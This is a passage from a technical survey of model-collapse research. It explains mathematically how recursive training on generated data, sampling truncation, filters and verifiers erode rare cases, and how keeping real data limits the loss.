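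Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If we write the factor as 1 + ε, then ε has mean zero and variance 2/(M − 1). For small ε, ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, which averages about −1/(M − 1). The logarithm of the variance therefore falls by about 1/(M − 1) per round on average. Its typical fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the downward drift eventually exceeds them.

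With M = 100, the logarithm of the variance falls on average by about 0.0101 per round, or 1.01 over 100 rounds. The median variance is then $e^{-1.01}$, or about 0.36, times the original. About two thirds of individual chains end up between 0.09 and 1.5 times the original variance.

The effect on the tails is far larger. A variance of 0.36 means a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value that was three standard deviations from the mean is now five away. If the mean has not moved, the probability of a value at least that far out falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.6 million, a roughly 4,000-fold drop.

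In practice the mean moves too. Over 100 rounds with M = 100, its root-mean-square shift equals one original standard deviation. If it moves that far to the right while the variance falls to 0.36, the right tail keeps about a third of its original probability, and the left tail's probability drops to about 1 in 60 billion. Chance therefore partly determines which rare cases survive, even when two chains lose the same amount of variance.

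### The average chain and the typical chain

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, ran 10,000 such chains with M = 100 and an original variance of 1. For simplicity, they treated the mean as known. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of the chains after 100 rounds and in over 70% after 500. By then, the largest variance was above 10,000. A few chains with very large variances keep the average variance at 1 while most chains collapse.

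These few chains also help to explain an odd feature of the theorem in the *Nature* paper. The theorem allows the original data to have any distribution, provided the sample variance is not zero. Every round fits a bell curve with unbiased estimates of the mean and variance, always to a sample of the same size. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance then goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original distribution grows without limit. (They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)

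In any single chain, the steps of the mean shrink as the variance shrinks, and *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the distance from the real data settles at a finite value with probability 1. The expected distance still grows without limit because a few extreme chains dominate it. For this reason, Xu and colleagues argue that the probability of collapse is more useful than the average error. Developers of a large model can run only one chain, so they never see the average of many.

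Larger datasets slow the loss. The total drift in the log variance is roughly the sum of 1/M over all rounds, where M is the size of each round's dataset, so the variance can stay above zero forever only if M grows fast enough to keep this sum finite. According to *Context Collapse*, the dataset must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. If it starts at 100 samples and grows with the square of the round number, the typical variance levels off at about 98% of its original value, but the hundredth round needs a million samples.

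If the dataset grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, the variance still goes to zero in theory. But if it starts at 100 samples, the typical variance would take about $10^{43}$ rounds to fall to 0.36 of the original. A proof that the variance eventually vanishes can therefore be correct but have no practical importance.

Suresh and colleagues give an explicit limit on the time for datasets of constant size. The probability that the standard deviation is still above a value ε after k rounds is at most

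$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{-k/(4M-1)}.$$

With M = 100, this guarantees that after about 2,100 rounds at least 95% of chains have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation. With M = 5,000, the guarantee requires about 106,000 rounds. The guarantee is cautious, since the drift calculation suggests that about 1,300 rounds are enough for M = 100, and the paper lists closing this gap as future work. The paper also proves a similar limit for a mixture of two bell curves, using an approximate estimation method.

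### Text that depends on context

Words in real text depend on the words before them. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple language model that predicts the next token from a fixed-length context. Training sets each token's probability to the fraction of times it followed that context in the training data. The discrete case therefore applies to each context separately, and the sample size n is the number of training examples with that context, not the size of the whole dataset.

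This makes a large dataset less protective than it looks. Suppose a phrase such as "the biopsy showed" appears 20 times in an archive and two words follow it equally often. Seddik and colleagues define total collapse as the point at which the model always continues a context with the same token. They prove that it is certain under replacement, and that a token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. Let $S_0$ be the probability that two random continuations are the same, and s the number of possible continuations. The expected number of rounds T until total collapse then satisfies

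$$1+\frac{1-S_0}{1-1/s}(n-1)\;\le\; E[T]\;\le\; 1+(1-S_0)\,n(n-1).$$

For the biopsy phrase, $S_0$ is 0.5 and s is 2, so the model takes between 20 and 191 rounds on average to be reduced to one word. In the paper's simulations, with sample sizes of 10 to 400, the time grew roughly in proportion to the sample size n, which suggests that the upper limit is too high. Diversity within a context is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, as in the Wright–Fisher model.

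The result probably exaggerates the danger to modern language models. It treats the probabilities for each context as separate, so what the model learns from "the biopsy showed" doesn't affect its predictions after "the biopsy revealed". In a neural network it does, so the effective sample for a rare phrase is larger than the number of times that exact phrase appears. The analysis also covers only one context at a time, with the same number of examples in every round, but in a real chain a rare context can become rarer or disappear.

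### Why maximum likelihood does not correct the drift

Most statistical models learn by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) explains why this leads to collapse in a large class of models called exponential families. The fit of these models depends only on a fixed set of averages of the data. For a bell curve, these are the average value and the average squared value.

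Maximum likelihood picks the parameters for which the model's expected averages equal the averages in the sample. The averages in the next sample vary randomly around these values, and the learner then fits the new averages, with no correction toward the real data. Each average is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. A martingale that stays within fixed limits must eventually settle, and this one can settle only when sampling no longer changes it, which requires every item in the dataset to have the same value.

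One example is the Ising model, a physics model in which each item is a row of N units that point up or down. If the units do not influence one another, they eventually all point up or all point down, and the chance that they all point up equals the share that pointed up at the start. In the simulations, the time this took was roughly proportional to N × M.

If the units influence one another, the outcome can be less extreme. The chain may end with, say, seven units pointing up in every item, though which seven they are still varies from item to item. Collapse then removes variety only in the quantity the model tracks.

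The general argument requires averages with fixed limits, so it does not cover the bell curve or the Poisson distribution. The *Nature* theorem covers the bell curve, and Jangjoo and colleagues show separately that the mean of a Poisson distribution falls to zero. For a bell curve, strict maximum likelihood estimates the variance by dividing by M instead of M − 1, which makes the estimate slightly too small in every round and roughly doubles the speed of collapse. With M = 100, the typical variance after 100 rounds is about 13% of the original instead of 36%.

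They also calculate that expected entropy, a measure of variety, falls faster in models with more parameters. The calculation assumes far more data than parameters, and they point out that large neural networks operate in a very different regime, so the result does not imply that larger networks must collapse faster.

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) extends the result beyond particular families of distributions, to items that can be numbers, words or whole curves. If each learner fits its data exactly and no outside data arrives, the distribution converges with probability 1 to a single point, and which point it is depends on chance.

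### Assumptions behind the proofs

All of these results concern replacement, where each model trains only on data generated by the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues' general formula allows each dataset to include original data and data from the previous round, but they set both shares to zero for the proofs. Seddik and colleagues call training on generated data alone a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Adding real data can prevent collapse, and in some of the models that Jangjoo and colleagues studied, one real item per round was enough.

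The calculations also assume independent draws by plain sampling, and so they leave out anything that favors likely outputs.

The assumption of a perfect learner matters most for the claim that an absent case can never return. A neural network usually gives some probability to outputs it has never seen, which statisticians call smoothing. A rare diagnosis could therefore reappear after a round without it, but the network may be just as likely to produce a diagnosis that does not exist.

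Gilestro used artificial data with known probabilities to measure how far trained networks depart from pure drift. Two kinds of sequence-generating network lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts because they smoothed the probabilities, but they also preserved false variants. An image autoencoder lost variety faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs. In a test on handwritten digits with no real data added, an autoencoder went from thirty kinds of output to one within fifteen rounds.

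This conflicts with the conclusion Benati and colleagues drew from their 30-state experiment, that the time of the first loss does not depend on the type of model. Their experiment used one small network and a simple task with plenty of data, so it offers little support for such a general claim. Gilestro could reproduce each departure by adding one setting to the drift model, either a small rate of random mutation for smoothing or a temperature for concentration.

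Smoothing also makes survival harder to measure, because a network can give every rare case some probability and still get the proportions badly wrong. Counting the surviving cases then understates the model's errors. For such networks, Gilestro instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which rises when the model gives too little probability to cases that occur in reality.

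## 2024 to 2026: what is lost when likely or approved outputs are preferred

Chance can raise or lower the share of a rare condition, and these changes are smaller in larger datasets. A preference for likely outputs lowers the share in every round, whatever the size of the dataset. Suppose each model learns its training data perfectly but generates at a mild temperature of 0.9. The effect compounds, so ten rounds at 0.9 are equivalent to one round at about 0.35. In the earlier example of a single X-ray report, the rare condition starts with a probability of 0.1%. The first round halves that probability, and after ten rounds it is about 1 in 157 million.

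Flaws in an image generator's sampling procedure can distort the data in one direction too, as can filters that discard unwanted outputs.

### An error that stops falling

Developers expect a model's error to fall as its training data grows, usually along a power law known as a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the authors worked out what happens to this law when the training data comes from another model. They assume that the frequencies of outcomes also follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. If i is an outcome's rank, with 1 for the most common, its probability is

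$$p_i \propto i^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

A larger exponent β means that probability falls faster with rank, so the tail is shorter.

Their simplest learner only memorizes. It answers correctly for any outcome that appeared at least once in its T training examples and fails on all others. Its error E on real data is therefore the total probability of the outcomes it has never seen. With real training data,

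$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)}.$$

Now suppose the training data comes from a generator that produces only the k most common outcomes. The error becomes

$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

The first term covers outcomes that the generator can produce but that are missing from the T examples by chance. The second covers everything beyond rank k, and more generated data does not reduce it. Once T passes about $k^\beta$, the second term is larger and the error levels off.

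With β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the second term is $1{,}000^{-1/2}$, or about 0.032. The first term falls to the same value at T = $1{,}000^{3/2}$, or about 31,600 examples.

| Training examples (T) | Error with real data | Error with the tail cut at rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,600 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.033 |

Increasing the number of examples from a million to a billion cuts the error by 90% with real data, but only by about 20% with generated data. These values are approximate because the formulas leave out constant factors. The exact probability beyond rank 1,000 is about 2.4%.

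A finite dataset also cuts the tail by chance, even under plain sampling. An outcome much rarer than 1 in $T_0$ is probably missing from a set of $T_0$ real examples, so the output of a generator trained on that set effectively ends near rank $T_0^{1/\beta}$. With β = 3/2, that is about rank 290 for an archive of 5,000 reports and about rank 6,300 for one of 500,000. More real data moves this cutoff to rarer outcomes, but if top-p sampling with p = 0.95 chose among whole outcomes, it would keep 234 of them however large the archive was.

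Top-p sampling also keeps removing outcomes, because each round cuts about 5% of the remaining probability. With perfect learners and unlimited data, the number of outcomes would fall from 234 to 62, 29, 17 and then 12 over the next four rounds. A condition with a probability of 0.1% ranks about 53rd in this distribution, so it would disappear in the third round. Top-k sampling with a constant k would remove nothing more after the first round.

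Lowering the temperature makes the tail thinner without cutting it off. At temperature τ, the exponent changes from β to β′ = β/τ, and the error falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta'}$. There is no floor, but progress is slower. With β = 3/2 and a temperature of 0.5, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of 8 times. (The paper's text links a narrower tail to a smaller exponent and a temperature above 1, but its formulas imply the reverse.)

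Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on an arithmetic task and on text. In the arithmetic task, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. Random pairs rarely have a large greatest common divisor, and the network learns new divisors in sudden bursts. When the researchers trained a network only on another network's output, it failed to learn some of the divisors that a network trained on correct data had learned.

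For text, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. The model read the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9. The next model learned only from those 32 tokens. The first generated dataset was still useful, though less so than real text, and the second was much less useful. All rounds used the same truncated sampling, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss would have occurred without truncation.

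Mixing in a random 2% of the original text considerably reduced the loss. This fits the theory, in which a share π of real data ends the plateau once T reaches about $k^\beta/\pi$. In the worked case, 2% real data would end it at about 1.6 million examples. This result holds only when each question has one right answer. In ordinary text, where many continuations are possible, the generated part of the mix keeps distorting the probabilities.

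Another option is to obtain real examples of rare outcomes only. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this restores the original scaling law if the added data starts almost exactly at the cutoff, and they call data from deeper in the tail worthless. They base that judgment on how the overall error scales. In the worked case, real examples from rank 4,000 onward would still halve the error floor, and the learner could learn outcomes from them that it otherwise could not.

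### Diffusion models that blur and copy

As a diffusion model removes noise from an image, a neural network estimates at each step which change would make the image more probable. These estimates become unstable as the noise approaches zero, so samplers stop slightly early, at a time $t_0$, and leave a little noise behind. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, show that this is enough to cause a drift away from the real data, even if the network has learned perfectly. In one round, the early stop turns a value x into

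$$e^{-t_0/2}\,x + \sqrt{1-e^{-t_0}}\;Z,$$

where Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The original value shrinks slightly and noise takes its place. The next model learns the blurred data, and its sampler blurs it again.

The analysis assumes that a fixed share α of the training data is fresh real data. The chain then settles on a blend of copies of the real distribution, each blurred a different number of times. With 10% fresh data, about 35% of the blend has passed through the sampler more than ten times.

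As the share of fresh data approaches zero, the blend approaches a bell curve with variance 1. Unlike in the late collapse described in earlier sections, the variance does not vanish and may rise, but the distribution loses its original shape. For example, two equal clusters centered on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, merge into a single hump after 16 passes if $t_0$ is 0.1.

To measure how much of the shape survives, Khelifa and colleagues split the distribution into components of increasing degree n. The first two degrees describe the mean and the spread, while higher ones describe finer features such as tails and separate clusters. The final blend keeps this fraction of each component:

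$$m_n = \frac{\alpha e^{-n t_0/2}}{1-(1-\alpha)e^{-n t_0/2}}.$$

With 10% fresh data and $t_0$ = 0.1, 49% of the degree-2 component remains, but only 13% of the degree-10 component. Increasing the share of fresh data to half raises these to 83% and 44%. The stopping time $t_0$ has an even larger effect. With $t_0$ = 0.001 and 10% fresh data, 95% of the degree-10 component remains, so a sampler that stops very late does little damage of this kind.

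The authors therefore propose stopping later in each successive round. They prove that if $t_0$ shrinks toward zero, a chain with no other errors returns to the real distribution. In a 50-round simulation with a mixture of bell curves, the error headed toward zero when $t_0$ shrank but leveled off when it was constant. With real networks, $t_0$ can shrink only so far, because their estimates are least reliable near the end.

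They also ran eight rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The images approached the predicted end state faster with more fresh data, consistent with the theory. They also lost fine detail, especially when there was little fresh data. The authors attribute this loss to imperfect learning, because early stopping adds pixel noise, which would increase fine detail. The theory therefore identifies a real source of drift, but it does not explain the loss of fine detail, which was the most visible damage in this test.

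*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that early models in a chain trained on CIFAR-10 produced new images, while later ones copied their training images. The researchers trained every model from scratch under replacement, on sets of 1,024 to 32,768 images, and measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest training image. The average distance fell almost exponentially from round to round, though more slowly with larger sets. With only 1,024 images, even the first model copied. Once a model only copies, the calculations for genetic drift apply to individual images.

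The generated images gathered in many tight clusters that together covered roughly the same area as before, a change that variance measures poorly. Shi and colleagues therefore estimated entropy from the distance between each training image and its nearest neighbor in the set. This estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying measure, much stronger than that of variance. They conclude that falling entropy drives the copying. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the entropy estimate and the copying measure both depend on nearest-neighbor distances and tend to fall together when images cluster.

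Their remedy is better evidence for the claim. They selected training sets with high entropy from a pool of real and generated images, which slowed the shift to copying and improved FID. The method favors images unlike the rest, which should help rare cases, but defective images may also be unlike the rest.

### Filters that reward closeness

Most quality filters instead favor outputs that resemble known good examples. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied what happens when those examples are incomplete. They consider institutions, such as hospitals and banks, that cannot pool their records for privacy reasons. Each one compares generated data with its own records and keeps the closest matches. A hospital that has never recorded a condition would give a low score even to an accurate report of it.

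Their theory uses bell curves and assumes that data accumulate across rounds. In each round, the current model generates more samples than needed, and a filter lets only the share closest to a target into the pool. Without the filter, the expected variance levels off, at about 99% of the original with 200 samples per round. With the filter, the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, and it can fall faster with a stricter filter.

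Even a lenient filter can remove much of the variance. If it discards only the 10% of samples farthest from the center of the distribution, the rest have about 62% of the full set's variance. With samples large enough to make chance effects negligible, replacing the training data each round leaves under 1% of the original variance after ten rounds. Adding to the data instead leaves 45% after ten rounds and 20% after a hundred, when the original data makes up only 1 part in 101 of the pool. Simulations by Qiao and colleagues showed the same pattern under accumulation, with a fast early loss followed by a long, slow decline.

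The proof assumes that the filter has a single target. If the reference data has several clusters, a filter could keep samples near each of them in the right proportions, and the variance would not have to vanish. Such a filter would protect a rare cluster only if the reference data included it.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that institutions build a joint reference without exchanging records. One version is a Wasserstein barycenter, an average distribution chosen so that probability has to move as little as possible in total to reach it from each institution's data. In their experiments, filters with local references failed on skewed data, and joint references reduced the loss of diversity. But because a barycenter blends distributions instead of pooling them, the barycenter of two narrow clusters lies between them, where neither institution has cases. A condition that only one hospital in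 ten has recorded could therefore still be distorted or underrepresented in the joint reference.

### When a verifier preserves the tail

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, are more optimistic about filtering. They prove that errors grow exponentially over repeated training without enough real data or some other safeguard. In their method, the model filters its own outputs by its internal confidence, with no outside check. They derive bounds on the error for finite samples and conclude that this filter alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data is generated. The theory extends to language models under certain conditions.

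A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still lose rare cases. If it drops a condition with a probability of 0.1% and rescales the rest, no event's probability changes by more than 0.001, which would hardly count against a limit on overall error. A model also tends to be less confident where it has seen few examples, so a confidence filter may discard correct reports of rare conditions along with mistakes. The filter uses only what the model already contains, so it cannot bring back a condition the model has lost.

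*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a remedy, ForTIFAI, with nearly the opposite rule. It ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, so training concentrates on the less certain ones. With this method, a model tolerates 2.3 times as much generated data before it collapses. Fu and colleagues remove outputs that are probably wrong, while ForTIFAI stops familiar text from dominating training. ForTIFAI seems safer for rare cases because it never excludes a token for being improbable, though the model will also learn from improbable errors.

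An outside verifier, which may be a person or a better model, can add information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2026) proves for linear regression that such a verifier prevents collapse. In the long run, however, the model converges to the answer the verifier assumes, which may be wrong. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) likewise argues that verification moves the collapse toward the outputs the verifier favors most. A verifier that is wrong about a rare disease would pass its error on to the model.

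*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) tested imperfect verifiers on two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarizing news. In both, models trained on unfiltered generated data collapsed, and selecting the data with imperfect verifiers prevented this. According to Qiao and colleagues, the selection for language models used scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. If every article has its own reference summary, a good summary of an unusual article can score as well as any other. But a filter that compares each report with a hospital's typical reports will score an unusual report lower, even if it is a good one.

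Exact checkers ignore how typical an output is. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts any valid mathematical proof, however strange. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) contrasts models trained on Lean-checked proofs, which have achieved strong results, with training loops that lack a lasting outside signal and tend to under-sample rare cases.

Even a perfect checker can shift the data toward common cases, because models make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts at a common type of problem are correct, but only 30% at a rare type. Keeping only the correct attempts would then cut the rare type's share relative to the common one by two thirds. The developer can compensate by generating more attempts at the rare type, but only if they know it exists.

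Small differences in acceptance also matter if the process repeats. Suppose a quality filter for medical reports accepts 95% of common reports and 80% of reports of a rare condition. If each round's accepted reports replace the previous training data, the condition's share falls by about 16% per round, and after ten rounds it is less than a fifth of what it was. A verifier therefore preserves the tail only if the generator still produces rare cases and they pass about as often as common ones, or if the developer corrects for the difference. Overall accuracy does not show whether rare cases pass less often, so the developer has to measure their acceptance separately.

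### Adding noise to restore variety

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tried to reverse the preference for likely outputs. They first examined how training on generated problems changed the school mathematics skills of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another Meta model. The model improved at problems about money, where it was already strong, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak.

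Their method, KITE, prompts the model for new questions that target its weak skills and raises the probability of less likely tokens during generation. It multiplies each token's probability by $r^a$ and rescales the results. Here $r$ is the token's rank, with 1 for the most probable, and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment, which was 0.75 in the experiments. In the X-ray example, the rare condition has rank 3, and its probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. But KITE also multiplies the probability of the 10,000th-ranked token, which is probably nonsense, by 1,000 before rescaling.

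The method therefore needs a way to remove bad questions and wrong answers. The model writes ten answers to each new question, and KITE keeps the questions on which plausible answers disagree moderately. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then supplies checked answers. This scheme is a form of accumulation with an outside verifier.

After five rounds, KITE had the highest average score for each of five models across four mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but the margins were small. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 45.2% with KITE, compared with 44.6% after training on the human data alone. KITE still reached 44.9% without the noise, a difference that could be due to chance. The average fell to 43.2% when KITE no longer targeted weak skills, so targeting contributed far more than the noise did.

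The noise may matter more for ordinary text. Luo and colleagues adapted the Wikipedia experiment of Shumailov and colleagues to the same Llama model. With text generated at a temperature of 1, perplexity on real articles rose in each of five rounds. With KITE, perplexity stayed stable, and the generated text had a range of perplexities closer to that of human writing. This version of KITE did not target weak skills, but it still selected examples by disagreement, so the improvement can't be attributed to the noise alone.

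They also offer a theoretical reason why lost variance is harmful, using linear regression. Let the inputs have d dimensions, with covariance $\Sigma_\star$ in the real data and $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ in the training data. With T training examples and random noise of variance σ² in the labels, the expected extra error on real data is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T-d-1}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_\star\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right).$$

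With ten independent dimensions and two matching covariances, the trace is 10. If the training data loses 99% of its variance in one dimension, the trace rises to 109 and the error is about 11 times as large.

In this case, roughly 11 times as much training data would make up for the loss, because a little variation remains in every dimension. If one dimension had no variance, no amount of data would help, much as with the cut tail in *A Tale of Tails*. Adding noise can restore the variation, but the proof assumes that the labels still follow the true rule. More varied reports in the X-ray archive are therefore useful only if a person or model that knows the rare condition can label them correctly.

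## 2024 to 2026: how much real data prevents the loss

The proofs that variety shrinks to nothing assume that each round discards all earlier data. Developers seldom work that way. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that human and generated text both accumulate in such datasets, and in April 2024 they argued that models avoid collapse if developers add new data to the old instead of replacing it. Other researchers later proved that even a tiny share of generated data can do lasting harm. The two sides define collapse differently, and we can't tell from either definition whether rare cases survive.

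### Replacement against accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two schemes in linear regression, using a framework from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. Each label is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise of variance σ², and the learner estimates the weights. The round 0 model fits T real examples. Every later round reuses the same T inputs, computes their labels from the latest estimated weights and adds new noise.

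Let $\hat w_n$ be the weights of the n-th model in the chain, counting the round 0 model as the first. Let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in the n-th batch of labels causes in a fit to that batch alone. Under replacement, each model inherits the previous weights and adds one new error:

$$\hat w_{n+1} = \hat w_n + e_{n+1}.$$

The errors are independent, and each adds the same expected squared error on real data, σ²d/(T − d − 1). The n-th model therefore has n times the expected squared error of the first.

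Under accumulation, the learner fits n + 1 batches at once. Because all the batches share the same inputs, the result is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n fits average to $\hat w_n$, and the new batch alone would give $\hat w_n + e_{n+1}$, so

$$\hat w_{n+1} = \frac{n\hat w_n + (\hat w_n + e_{n+1})}{n+1} = \hat w_n + \frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

Squaring turns the factor 1/(n + 1) into 1/(n + 1)², and the expected error of the n-th model is

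$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The tenth model has 10 times the error of the first under replacement, but only 1.55 times under accumulation. The error under accumulation never rises more than about 65% above the first model's, however many models follow.

The larger dataset explains only part of this advantage. If a developer discards all old data but generates a bigger set each time to match the size of the accumulated pool, the error added by the nth model shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/n², and the total grows without limit. It is 2.9 times the original error at the tenth model and 7.5 times at the thousandth.

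Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totaling about 470 million tokens. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories. In the last column, generated data replaces the earlier data, and the generated dataset grows to match the size of the accumulated pool.

| | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Fourth, growing replacement |
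|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested |
| Same as first row, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Same fifth, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Accumulation lowered the loss in every row, but the generated data may account for little of the improvement. Except in the fourth row, each model was trained for one pass over its data, so a model with four times as much data also took four times as many training steps. With a fifth of the stories, three passes over the original data alone gave a loss of 1.99, compared with 2.28 for one pass over the accumulated pool, which was four times as large.

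The original stories are also an odd substitute for real data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them at a kindergarten reading level. They contain few of the rare cases found in human writing, so the experiment is a poor test of whether accumulation preserves those cases.

A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules gave a similar result. Over eight successive models, its test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation but got much worse under replacement, mostly in the first round of training on generated shapes.

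The third experiment used a variational autoencoder trained on about 200,000 photographs of faces. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the output eventually shrank to a single face. When generated images accumulated alongside the earlier data, the error still rose, but far more slowly, and the faces still varied in major features such as gender. However, the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories.

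The autoencoder could still reproduce glasses and hats when it compressed and rebuilt real test photographs. The paper suggests that these details came to occupy a smaller part of the space from which the model draws new faces. If so, the model could still represent an uncommon feature but almost never generated it, and the next training set would contain almost no examples of it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded. By that standard, they disputed Alemohammad and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed set of real data only delays the damage, because they read the published curves for faces as leveling off.

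### Stability with a fixed set of real data

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, had already found conditions under which a fixed set of real data is enough. In their scheme, every round trains on all the original data plus output from the latest model, and training continues from that model instead of starting afresh. If the type of model can represent the real distribution perfectly, retraining is stable when the ratio of generated to real items is below 1/2, which means that generated items make up less than a third of the training set. A model that fits less well needs a smaller ratio.

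Stable here means that a chain starting close enough to the best attainable model moves back toward it. For a perfect model type, each round near the best model multiplies the remaining deviation by at most g/(1 − g), which is one third if g = 1/4. The theorem assumes unlimited samples. A second theorem shows that with limited samples the chain stays near the best model without quite reaching it.

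The threshold of 1/2 is stricter than necessary for some models. When the model is a bell curve, each new mean is a weighted average of the real mean and the previous one, so its deviation from the real mean is multiplied by g/(1 + g) each generation, where g is the ratio of generated to real data. That factor is below 1 for any g, so the mean is stable with any amount of real data. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

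Their image experiments gave similar results. With a strong diffusion model, training on CIFAR-10 was stable at every ratio from 0 to 1. Training on 70,000 faces was stable at ratios below 0.5, but FID could diverge at higher ratios. In these diffusion models, recall rose over the rounds while precision fell, so an unstable chain does not always lose variety first.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derived a limit for training sets of constant size in which a share r is original real data. The accumulated shift away from the real distribution is at most proportional to

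$$\frac{1-(1-r)^i}{r}$$

after i rounds. This can never exceed 1/r, so with 10% real data the bound stops at ten rounds' worth of error. With 1% it stops at a hundred rounds' worth, and as r approaches zero it grows with every round, as under replacement.

Accumulation can also require too much computation, because each training set is larger than the last. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, therefore tested a third scheme, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a subset of constant size. They compared it with replacement and accumulation on bell curves, kernel density estimation (which builds a smooth curve from individual data points) and the fine-tuning of language models. Replacement led to collapse in every task. Accumulation kept the test loss stable, and the subsets led to gradual degradation.

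The subsets are a serious weakness for rare cases. By round 9, the X-ray archive has 5,000 real reports and 45,000 generated ones. A random subset of 5,000 would include about 500 real reports and have a 59% chance of including none of the five real reports of the rare condition.

### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 conference paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, gives the main contrary result. According to the summary in *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The effect tends to be worse in larger models, up to the point where a model has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly.

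*Strong Model Collapse* uses a different set-up from the work on accumulation, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In it, a learner trains once on a mix of correct labels and labels from a flawed source. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse* that this involves no chain of models.

A simple average shows why such a small share matters. Suppose all records have a variance of 1, and 0.1% of them come from a source whose average is off by 1. The estimated average is then off by 0.001 however many records there are, a squared error of one millionth. Until there are about a million records, chance causes a larger error, so the flaw hardly shows. Beyond that, more data of the same mix brings almost no further improvement.

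In the regression chain, the generator learned from T examples, so its errors shrink as T grows, whereas the flawed source in *Strong Model Collapse* stays equally flawed. The result in *Strong Model Collapse* is therefore the better guide when one widely used model fills the web with the same mistakes, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is better when each new generator learns from more data than the last. Both results can hold for the same model, because its error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

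### When the real share approaches zero

When generated data accumulates and no new real data is added, real data becomes an ever smaller share of the pool. Barzilai and Shamir asked whether models can stay accurate anyway. They start with n real records and add n generated ones each round, fitting each model to the whole pool by maximum likelihood.

They prove that, with high probability, the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones stays below a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records per round, regardless of the number of rounds. This requires $n$ to grow with the planned number of rounds, but only as a power of its logarithm, so a thousand times as many rounds would require only moderately more records in each.

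The proof requires the model's log-probabilities to change smoothly with its parameters, and the data to be informative about every parameter. All parameter settings must also give non-zero probability to the same set of outcomes. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately, partly because the usual last step of a language model gives every token a non-zero probability.

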